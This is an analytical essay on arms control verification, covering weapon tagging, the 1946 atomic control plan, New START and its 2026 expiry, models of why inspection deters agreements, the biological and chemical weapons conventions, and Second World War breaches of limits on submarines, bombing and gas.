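Their main example concerns missiles on mobile launchers. Suppose that a country has illegally placed 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of spotting any missile in the part they search. The chance that a given inspection finds a given missile is therefore 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. With four inspections a year for two years, each of the 100 missiles runs this risk eight times, making 800 chances altogether. The probability that inspectors find at least one is

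1 − (1 − 0.002)^800 ≈ 0.80.

The formula does not include the number of legal missiles, so inspectors would do as well under a ceiling of 1,000 as under a ceiling of 50. Applying the same calculation to other cases shows that the number of illegal missiles matters a great deal.

| Untagged missiles | Found within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 15% | 33% |
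| 50 | 33% | 55% | 86% |
| 100 | 55% | 80% | 98% |
| 200 | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A country could probably hide ten missiles for five years, but they would add little to an arsenal of hundreds. SIPRI's rule that large violations are harder to hide holds fairly well here.

The formula assumes that the missiles are scattered, so that each has an independent chance of being found. If the cheat parked all 100 in one spot, an inspection would either miss them all or almost certainly find at least one. The probability of discovery within two years would be 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. But missiles parked together are easier to destroy in one attack, and they were made mobile to avoid that.

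### Painted numbers and glitter

A tag could be as simple as a number painted on the side of a tank. In *Tags*, a chapter written a year later for the talks on conventional forces in Europe, Fetter and Garwin calculated how well such numbers would expose cheating. In their example, 20,000 legal tanks are spread over 50 sites, and a cheat adds 2,000 more with duplicate numbers. Each week inspectors visit two sites and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks. They catch the cheat only if they see the same number twice. The chance of that is about 1.4% in any one week and reaches 50% over a year.

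If every legal tank carries a tag that nobody can copy, inspectors can prove a violation by finding one tank without a tag. About one tank in eleven is untagged, so if inspectors examine 40 tanks at one site, the chance that all 40 are legal is (10/11)^40, or roughly 2%. A single visit therefore has about a 98% chance of exposing the violation. The violation is the same size with or without tags, and the inspectors' work at each site is similar, so the tags account for the whole difference.

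Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, had developed one such tag that used glitter paint over a serial number. When lit from different angles, the flakes reflect light in a pattern that is easy to record and very hard to reproduce. An electronic tag could hold a list of secret numbers and erase each one after sending it, so that a spy who intercepted a number could not reuse it. The inspected country would worry that tags contained transmitters, or that inspectors would learn military secrets while reading the tags. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as needed, so that the country could choose half at random and take them apart.

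The negotiations were a bigger worry than the cost. Even at $15,000 each, then the price of a new car, tags for the 142,200 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons that NATO wanted to permit would have cost only about $2 billion. But Fetter and Garwin warned that tagging could lead to endless technical discussion, which governments might use to avoid more basic disagreements.

### What tags cannot find

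Tags don't reveal a weapon that stays hidden. A country could exercise with its tagged tanks in full view and keep untagged ones in a warehouse until war was close. It could also hide weapons under a complete ban, but it would have no practised crews for them. Under a numerical limit, soldiers can train on the legal weapons, so they would know how to use the illegal ones on the day they came out of the warehouse. Fetter and Garwin called this difference "possibly decisive" in 1989 and decisive a year later.

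Tags make a secret stock more expensive. If inspectors watch the known factories, test ranges and repair shops, a cheating state can't take untagged missiles there and needs a second set of facilities. More people then know about the violation, and one of them may report it, or the crash of a train carrying the missiles may expose it.

Tags fail when definitions are vague, as the gas declaration of 1899 did. Fetter and Garwin also considered limiting the number of troops in Central Europe by giving each soldier an identity card with a thumbprint. But if an inspector found an armed man in uniform without a card, the man's government could say he was a policeman or a customs officer. They thought legal soldiers might also have their foreheads marked with ink in a crisis. The marks would help inspectors recognise soldiers only if the two sides had already agreed who counted as a soldier.

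Fetter and Garwin thought a cheat would never let inspectors near an untagged weapon, because excuses and delays would always be less damaging than getting caught. They worried that the rest of the world might come to accept only a missing tag as proof, so that a government that kept inspectors out could never be shown to have cheated. In practice, the accuser would usually have to act on a refused visit or a convoy that left just before the inspectors came. That evidence is weaker than an untagged missile but stronger than a disputed count.

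### A mine as a danger signal

American officials had tried to make violations recognisable in this way in 1946. That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to head a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They delivered their plan in March.

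The consultants did not believe that inspectors could enforce a simple promise not to build bombs. Uranium mines, reactors and plants for separating isotopes can all serve peaceful purposes, and the work is much the same for peaceful and military uses until close to the end, so inspectors would have had to judge what each owner intended. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want careers as policemen, and feared that those who did would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

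The plan would have taken the dangerous work away from nations and given it to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Nations could still have done work that the consultants considered safe, such as using radioactive isotopes in hospitals or running small research reactors under licence. A uranium mine or large reactor in national hands would then have been a danger signal, whatever its stated purpose. Ownership would have distinguished permitted mines from forbidden ones that looked the same, much as a tag does.

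The consultants also wanted the authority's plants spread among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain only a share of the total. It would still need time to turn the material into bombs, and because the seizure would be an open breach, other governments could use that time to respond.

One part of the plan still depended on choosing a point on a scale. The consultants hoped to make nuclear fuel safe for national use by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing it with isotopes that make it unsuitable for bombs, and somebody would have had to decide how much mixing was enough. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, since a bomb-maker would have to separate the isotopes again, but much less well for plutonium.

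The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added automatic punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, then introducing controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

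Baruch's additions and the two American atomic tests at Bikini that July made it easy for Moscow to refuse. The original plan would probably have failed as well, because it could make a breach obvious only if both governments handed over a whole industry. Stalin already had a large bomb project under way, and an international authority with mines and plants inside the Soviet Union would have opened a closed country to foreigners. Congress might also have balked at giving up an American monopoly.

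Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may own mines, enrichment plants and reactors if they accept inspection. Governments found this far easier to sign than the 1946 plan to put such facilities under international control, but it brought back arguments over what a plant is for. The best-known case is Iran's enrichment programme. The 1946 idea has since reappeared in proposals to register advanced AI chips and the data centres that hold them.

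### Serial numbers and hidden warheads

Negotiators did adopt a modest form of tagging. Under START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty, inspectors could read a "unique identifier" on each missile made for a mobile launcher, usually from its canister, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. New START, in force from 2011, extended identifiers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* calls these identifiers tags, but they were serial numbers that each country applied to its own weapons, more like the painted number than the glitter tag.

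The numbers were useful because inspectors could compare them with the database the two countries exchanged. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives an example of how notifications, satellites and inspections worked together. Russia had to notify Washington 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, and again when it arrived. Satellites could look for the missile on the way, and inspectors could later read its number. A missile whose number was not in the database, or that was in the wrong place, would have contradicted Russia's own data.

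New START set three ceilings for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The last ceiling was meant to prevent breakout by stopping either side from keeping many empty launchers in reserve. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but they had to carry identifiers and stay at specified places away from the launchers.

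Warheads carried no tags, so New START required each side to declare how many sat on each deployed missile. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and count the objects under its nose cone, which the host could cover to protect their design. If they counted five warheads on a missile declared to carry four, the declaration was false, even if the country's total was well below the limit of 1,550. The declarations divided a total that nobody could check into several hundred smaller counts that inspectors could check one at a time.

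Ten of the 18 inspections allowed each year could include a count of the warheads on one missile. If a country secretly overloaded one missile in ten, ten random counts would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of catching it each year. If it overloaded one in fifty, the chance would fall to 18%, but the country would also gain very few warheads.

### From counting to estimating

Both countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) blames American hostility and missile defences, while according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The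 Aftermath*, Putin made American support for Ukraine the main issue. In March 2023, Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* reported that Russia had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. The United States withheld its own data in response.

Both governments still promised to respect the three ceilings, but without inspectors the United States had to estimate Russian warheads from a distance. In its report on 2024, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, it concluded that Russian deployments had probably stayed near the warhead ceiling for long periods and might at times have slightly exceeded it. Such a finding is hard to act on. It resembles the American estimates of Soviet test yields, and the United States did not treat it as a reason to abandon the ceiling.

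In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes talks in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month extension, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. The Russian Foreign Ministry declared both countries free of any obligation. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the ceilings for as long as the United States did.

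DiNanno argued that the ceilings no longer made sense because they left out Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons and its new nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. They also left out China, which he expected to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Equal limits were the obvious choice for a treaty between Washington and Moscow. Setting limits is harder with a third country that has far fewer warheads, because an equal ceiling would either let China build up or require deep cuts from the other two. China has said that the larger powers must cut first.

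If the ceilings lapse, the number of deployed warheads could rise quickly, because New START never limited warheads in storage and many missiles on both sides carry fewer than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. It could also take hundreds of weapons from storage at bomber bases and load them within days or weeks. Including those in central depots, up to 800 weapons are available for its bombers. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Each arsenal could eventually nearly double, though the Federation thinks a full build-up is highly unlikely.

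The Federation also doubts that inspectors will be welcome again soon. One of its authors has proposed that states help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers. This could support limits like the 700 and the 800, but it would do less for a limit on warheads, which satellites cannot count.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He called that hard to do, but said "you only need about ten". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi's statement before the meeting left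 out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, with the United States alone or with China as well, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

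## What inspection reveals besides compliance

An inspector who visits a missile base to count warheads also sees how the guards patrol, how well the crews work and what else stands on the site. None of that is needed to check compliance, but it would help an enemy plan an attack. A government that intends to keep a limit may therefore refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms agreements are uncommon mainly because inspection reveals more than compliance. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the only reason, because a state could always let in enough inspectors to make cheating almost impossible, yet states seldom do.

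### How much inspection is too much

In their model, state B may arm and state A monitors it. The two divide a prize worth 1 a year. Each year A either offers B a share or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as an attack or an arms race. If B accepts the offer, it can still secretly invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds that year with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Satellites and spies give A some chance of detecting it without B's help, and inspectors raise that chance.

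A deal means that A gives B more than B would otherwise get, and stops if it catches B arming. B has reason to comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*) − *k*.

Here δ is the present value of 1 received next year, and *S* is what the two sides save by keeping the deal. *N* is what B could expect once armed, and *P* is what it would get if A caught it. The left side is the reward B would risk by arming, multiplied by the chance that A detects the arming. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The greater the temptation, the higher τ has to be.

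The second condition concerns A. Let *G*(τ) be what A could expect from a conflict begun while B is open to inspection, and *F* what B could expect with no deal. *G* rises with τ if inspectors learn things of military use. B, for its part, could expel the inspectors and then arm. A deal can satisfy both only if

1 + δ*G*(τ) + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*F*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value of the whole prize over time. If the two parties' alternatives add up to more than that, no division of the prize will keep both in the deal.

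An arms control deal needs enough transparency to deter the inspected state from cheating, but too much would tempt its rival to exploit what it learns. No deal is possible if the transparency needed to deter cheating would also tempt the rival, and satellites and spies alone cannot provide that much.

Some invented figures show how this works. Let δ be 0.9, so that the whole prize is worth 10. Without a deal, A and B would enter a conflict. A could expect 6.5 from it and B 3, and the conflict would destroy the other 0.5. Once armed, B could expect 7. Arming costs 0.1 a year and has a 10% chance of success. Satellites and spies would catch B 20% of the time. Suppose also that each further ten percentage points of detection shifts some of a conflict's value from B to A.

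| Value shifted to A per ten points | Detection needed to deter B (*m*) | Most that B can safely allow (*M*) | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.04 | 56% | 73% | Yes |
| 0.06 | 58% | 55% | No |
| 0.08 | 60% | 46% | No |

In the last two rows, the resulting conflict leaves the two sides with a total of 9.5 instead of 10, although neither side wanted to fight. The detection needed rises slightly down the table because A, with a better alternative to the deal, will concede less of the prize to B.

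The first row shows the model's most surprising result, that a deal is always possible if inspection reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. But the model assumes that A never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman accept that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, and the dispute over Soviet test yields suggests that the effect can be large.

### Palaces, cupboards and missile factories

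Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the most vivid case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States could not confirm the suspension from a distance. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991, and most of the biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

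One argument, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, is that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also organised his personal protection. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

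Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is plausible, but the second is more doubtful because, by their own account, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout the period. A clean report might not have stopped a government with that aim.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because nobody could build one unnoticed. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, since conscripts and civil aircraft could go to war at short notice. Inspection could have covered them, as Allied supervision of Germany had shown, but Britain resisted it. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". France would have seen how little Britain could do to honour its promise of protection against Germany. American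 officials feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

The naval half of this case is weaker than it looks. The Admiralty expected to miss only small excesses in tonnage, which it considered marginal, but Japan's *Mogami* cruisers had a large excess.

The Cold War evidence is the most detailed, and much of it is in an online appendix. In 1951 CIA analysts warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. They then studied which side would gain more from what inspectors happened to learn. In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had also decided against letting inspectors into their own missile factories. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspectors. By then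 satellites were better, and the negotiators had chosen to limit launchers, which satellites could detect, instead of missiles.

The INF talks went through a similar change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. Later it asked for access to a single missile factory and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would weaken the country.

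These records are hard to interpret because a government that dislikes an agreement can always object that inspection would allow espionage. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. Still, officials expressed the same worry about espionage in private papers as in public statements, and they had less reason to pretend in private.

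### Missile silos and fermenters

Vaynman has since offered a second explanation for the success of SALT I. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but analysts could not tell space rockets from long-range missiles because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. Better cameras surely helped too, but they would have been less useful if the two kinds of rocket had still looked alike.

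Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to generalise from this. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe grouped 24 technologies by both variables, and some changed groups over time.

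| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, at first without inspectors |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Production of nuclear material | Agreements with intrusive inspection |
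| Hard to tell apart | High | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

A missile silo is a large, fixed concrete structure with no civilian use. A satellite can find it, and an inspector who goes inside learns about one missile and little about the rest of the country. The equipment in a biological laboratory can have civilian uses, and inspecting it can reveal much more. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. To tell which, an inspector might have to take samples, read production records and question the staff. In a vaccine company, that could expose processes worth a great deal to a competitor. In a military laboratory that develops protection against germ warfare, it could show an enemy which diseases the country is not ready for.

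Nuclear plants are also hard to judge from outside, as the American consultants of 1946 knew. But the nuclear industry is fairly isolated, so inspecting it reveals little about the host's other forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. They mentioned no danger to its wider defences, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

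Vaynman and Volpe's scheme fits the record well, although they classified the technologies themselves and some of the groups are small. The most favourable group contains only two technologies, long-range rockets and early satellites. They call the least favourable group a "dead zone" and expect military AI to belong to it. For technologies in this group, they suggest that states limit use instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol took this approach to gas. The drawback is that other states learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

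### Two conventions with different inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapon but has no system for checking that states comply. Its members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add one, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls among the reasons. The United States already knew that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret programme in breach of the convention. But according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia, mainly to keep inspectors out of its own biodefence laboratories.

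Members have been trying again since 2022, in a working group that can act only by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that the December 2025 session ended without a final report. By August 2026 the members had provisionally agreed on about 90% of a draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because no paragraph binds any state until all of them accept the whole draft. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group on 7 December 2026 that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A conference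 of all the members is due to consider the group's work in 2027.

The Biological Weapons Convention has had some value even without inspectors. CBW Events notes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the convention, because biological weapons are also unpredictable and most armies have little use for them.

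Chemical plants are about as hard to judge from outside as biological ones, and the chemical industry reaches into most of the economy. But chemical weapons have only a narrow military role, so inspectors are less likely to discover other military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why the Chemical Weapons Convention could include inspections. Companies then lobbied for limits on the inspections to protect trade secrets.

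The convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) describes how inspectors can watch every entrance throughout the inspection so nobody can smuggle weapons out. This power divided the American government during the negotiations in 1984. The office of the defence secretary wanted unimpeded access to all military and government sites. The Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could get into a secret American facility just by lodging a complaint.

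No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, though Syria offered an obvious occasion. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. More recent visits have depended on Syrian cooperation. The OPCW (2026), which runs the convention's inspections, reports that its staff went to a Syrian military base in January 2026 to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. They had postponed the visit in 2025 because nobody could guarantee their safety.

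Governments may avoid challenge inspections because an accuser has to give its reasons, which can reveal how it gathers intelligence. The accuser also risks finding nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Still, the possibility of a challenge may have deterred some states from cheating, though successful deterrence leaves no record.

### Who decides what is enough

In the model, *m* follows from B's temptation, but in practice governments and legislatures decide how much detection they require. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher made this point in her 1999 history of nuclear verification. As Daley summarises it, a government can use instruments to estimate how likely it is to catch a violation, but it must decide for itself how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a treaty can use this by treating every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody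 can verify the treaty.

In the second row of the table above, B complies once A can detect 56% of attempts, and B can safely allow A to detect up to 73%. If A's legislature insists on 80%, perhaps believing it is only being careful, it prevents an agreement that would have worked.

Politicians choose which combination of missed violations and false alarms to accept, but the monitoring instruments limit which combinations are possible, as they did for Soviet nuclear tests.

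Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks and doves quarrel over verification only because inspection is dangerous, and that if it were safe, both governments could accept as much of it as the most suspicious faction wanted. This assumes that the faction would then be satisfied, but the long delay over the 150-kiloton treaty suggests it would not be. In a later book, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by political events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

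### Does a ban require less disclosure?

Inspectors can often verify a ban more conclusively than a ceiling while learning less about the host's forces. Under a ceiling, the host usually has to disclose how many weapons it has and where they are, and inspectors have to keep returning to working bases to check. Once a state has destroyed every weapon of a banned type, it has none left to reveal. The INF Treaty's inspections were highly intrusive while the missiles were being scrapped, but the parties agreed in advance that the inspections would end. Negotiators can also make a ceiling less revealing by using tags or counting rules. Anderson and McDonald explain that Cold War negotiators adopted counting rules for warheads partly because neither side would have let inspectors count the actual warheads.

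The advantage disappears when a small violation would matter a great deal. Coe and Vaynman observe that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of a hundred. Ten hidden bombs would add a tenth to an arsenal of a hundred, but in a world without nuclear weapons they would give their owner a monopoly. In the numerical example, if arming raised B's expectations to only 5 instead of 7, the detection needed to deter it would fall from 53% to 9%. Satellites and spies already provide 20%, so A would need no inspectors.

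The abolition of all nuclear weapons would therefore be much harder to verify than the abolition of INF missiles. Warheads are also small, and inspectors would have to search for them in a state's most secret places. Low ceilings create a different problem because, as Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are small, like those in South Asia. If a country with twenty missiles reveals where they are, it may invite an attack on all of them.

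How much inspection reveals also depends on which activity the ban covers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants. They might need access to many military bases to check the second, because the work is quick, takes little space and resembles the testing of ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

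Negotiators can sometimes avoid inspection by banning more. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers of the 1920s could have outlawed all motor vehicles, civilian ones included. Nobody would then have had to decide whether a lorry belonged to an army, and spies could have reported any violation. But every country would have had to give up its lorries. A similar ban on fermenters would make biological weapons easier to police, but it would also stop the production of beer and most vaccines.

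## Keeping officers within limits in wartime

Inspectors and satellites help a government watch its rival, but in a war it also has to control its own officers. Schelling thought this was easier when the limit was qualitative rather than quantitative. The reason is probably that an officer who fires a gas shell under a "no gas" rule needs no other information to know that he has broken it, and neither do the gunners who loaded the shell.

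Suppose instead that an army may fire a hundred gas shells a day. No battery commander can tell whether his next shell will put the army over the limit. Headquarters has to divide the hundred into quotas, add up reports from the whole front and move unused allowances to wherever the fighting is worst. It often has to do this over telephone lines that the enemy is shelling.

Quotas also tempt commanders to exceed them. Suppose 20 divisions each have a quota of five shells a day and want to fire four a day on average, with random variation (a Poisson distribution). The army as a whole would want to exceed its ceiling of 100 shells on only about one day in 75, but any one division would want more than five on about one day in five. On a typical day, four divisions would reach their quotas and want to keep firing while the army was still under its ceiling. A general who fires a sixth shell can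 tell himself, usually correctly, that he has broken an internal rule but not the understanding with the enemy, an excuse he would not have for firing even one shell under a rule of "no gas".

A complete ban also lets headquarters keep gas shells out of officers' reach in a depot far from the front, much as it can put a lock on a nuclear weapon. If the army may use some gas, the shells have to be with the batteries.

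These advantages are largest when an officer cannot break the rule without knowing it. He knows what is in his own shells, for example, but many qualitative limits depend on facts he may not know, such as whether the ship in his periscope is a liner, which side of a border he is flying over, or whether the enemy fired first. In each of the four wartime breaches described below, officers or their crews misjudged or misreported such a fact.

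### The *Athenia*

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) compared how Britain and Germany observed limits on submarine attacks against merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. All three limits were qualitative, and both governments wanted them when the war began. The submarine limit broke down within weeks and the bombing limit within a year, but the gas limit lasted until the end of the war.

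International rules that Britain and Germany had reaffirmed in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States, so the German navy ordered its U-boats to obey. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, repeated the order by wireless on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war.

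That evening Fritz-Julius Lemp, captain of *U-30*, torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* 250 miles northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Lemp said he had taken it for an armed merchant cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both claims and points out that the evening was clear and the U-boat close. Other accounts, however, accept that the liner was blacked out.

The German government denied responsibility. Hitler and Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, believed at first that no U-boat could have sunk the ship, and they learned the truth only when Lemp returned at the end of the month. Lemp received no more than a mild rebuke. His log for the day disappeared, and in October a Nazi newspaper accused Churchill of sinking the ship. Britain had already concluded that the attack was deliberate and had taken defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of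 the 1936 rules. German submariners cited these measures when they asked for permission to attack merchant ships freely, and by October they were largely doing so.

Legro explains the sinking by the culture of the U-boat service, its shared beliefs about how to fight. Dönitz had trained his captains to attack trade and never to miss a chance, and they did not receive instructions on how to stop and search a ship until the eve of war. Dönitz was the one senior commander who suspected from the start that a U-boat was responsible. The Royal Navy, by contrast, saw little value in submarine attacks on trade. When the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* that December, it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and considered himself bound by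 international law.

The comparison is suggestive but involves only two captains. Eighteen U-boats were on station around Britain when the war began, with the same orders and training, and only one sank a liner that night. The captain of the *Salmon* had also had three months to think about the sinking of the *Athenia*.

### Twelve bombers over London

On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot an aircraft factory and oil installations east of London and dropped their bombs on the city. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London and was furious, and the air force sent the crews to the infantry. The bombs did little damage and killed four people, according to Legro, but Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about a hundred bombers set off for Berlin.

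Churchill may have known that the raid was a mistake. According to one account, which rests on a single uncorroborated interview, British codebreakers had read Hitler's order. Churchill had already asked in July for plans to bomb Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date. Hitler had earlier let a similar British breach pass. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, possibly without the Cabinet's approval, and Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had lost his head or that the air force had acted on its own.

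Legro attributes the difference to the two air forces. Since the First World War the Royal Air Force had taught that bombing could win a war by itself, chiefly by breaking civilian morale, and by 1940 its commanders were lobbying to try it. The Luftwaffe existed mainly to support the army, and in May it was doing so in France. Hitler also had reason to wait, since he still hoped that Britain would make peace. German restraint was selective. The Luftwaffe had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and historians disagree about whether those cities counted as defended and were therefore lawful targets.

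The German mass attacks on London began on 7 September. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, a study for the RAND Corporation, thought they had only a weak connection to the twelve lost bombers. Hitler had threatened an invasion that he could not risk, an assault from the air offered him a way out, and the raids on Berlin gave him an excuse. Sallagar also found that British leaders had misjudged what a reprisal would mean to their enemy. They expected a proportionate response, "tit for tat", but the Nazis called anything they wished to do a reprisal and answered British attacks with far heavier ones.

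British bombing escalated without any officer disobeying an order. The limit was on the kind of target, but crews did not have the equipment to find precise military targets at night, so they aimed at larger ones. In May 1940 the Cabinet let them attack targets that were "as closely related as possible" to military establishments, which in practice covered a great deal. When the government formally made civilian morale the main target in 1942, it was mostly approving what its bombers already did.

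### Gas that nobody answered

Both sides also made an effort to overlook incidents involving gas. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German high command correctly assumed that Polish headquarters had not ordered the attack, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors decided there was too little evidence and conceded only that one gas bomb might have fallen.

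In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Gas spread through the harbour and over the town, and Legro puts civilian deaths at about 1,000. The Allies censored the medical reports, though they could have blamed Germany for starting a gas war. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent that it was an accident, and the opponent believed him. This account of Anzio comes from one British official's recollection.

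Legro's explanation is again cultural. German doctrine depended on fast movement, and gas slowed an army down and filled its supply lines with special equipment. British officers disliked civilian chemists and technical weapons, and British airmen preferred high explosive. Legro compared it with three other explanations: Clausewitz's "friction", the idea that accidents in war are random; the security dilemma, in which each side strikes first for fear that the other will; and the view that armed forces always push for escalation. By his count, culture correctly predicted all seven outcomes he examined. The view that armed forces always push for escalation predicted three. Friction and the security dilemma predicted two each, and neither made a clear prediction about one of the seven.

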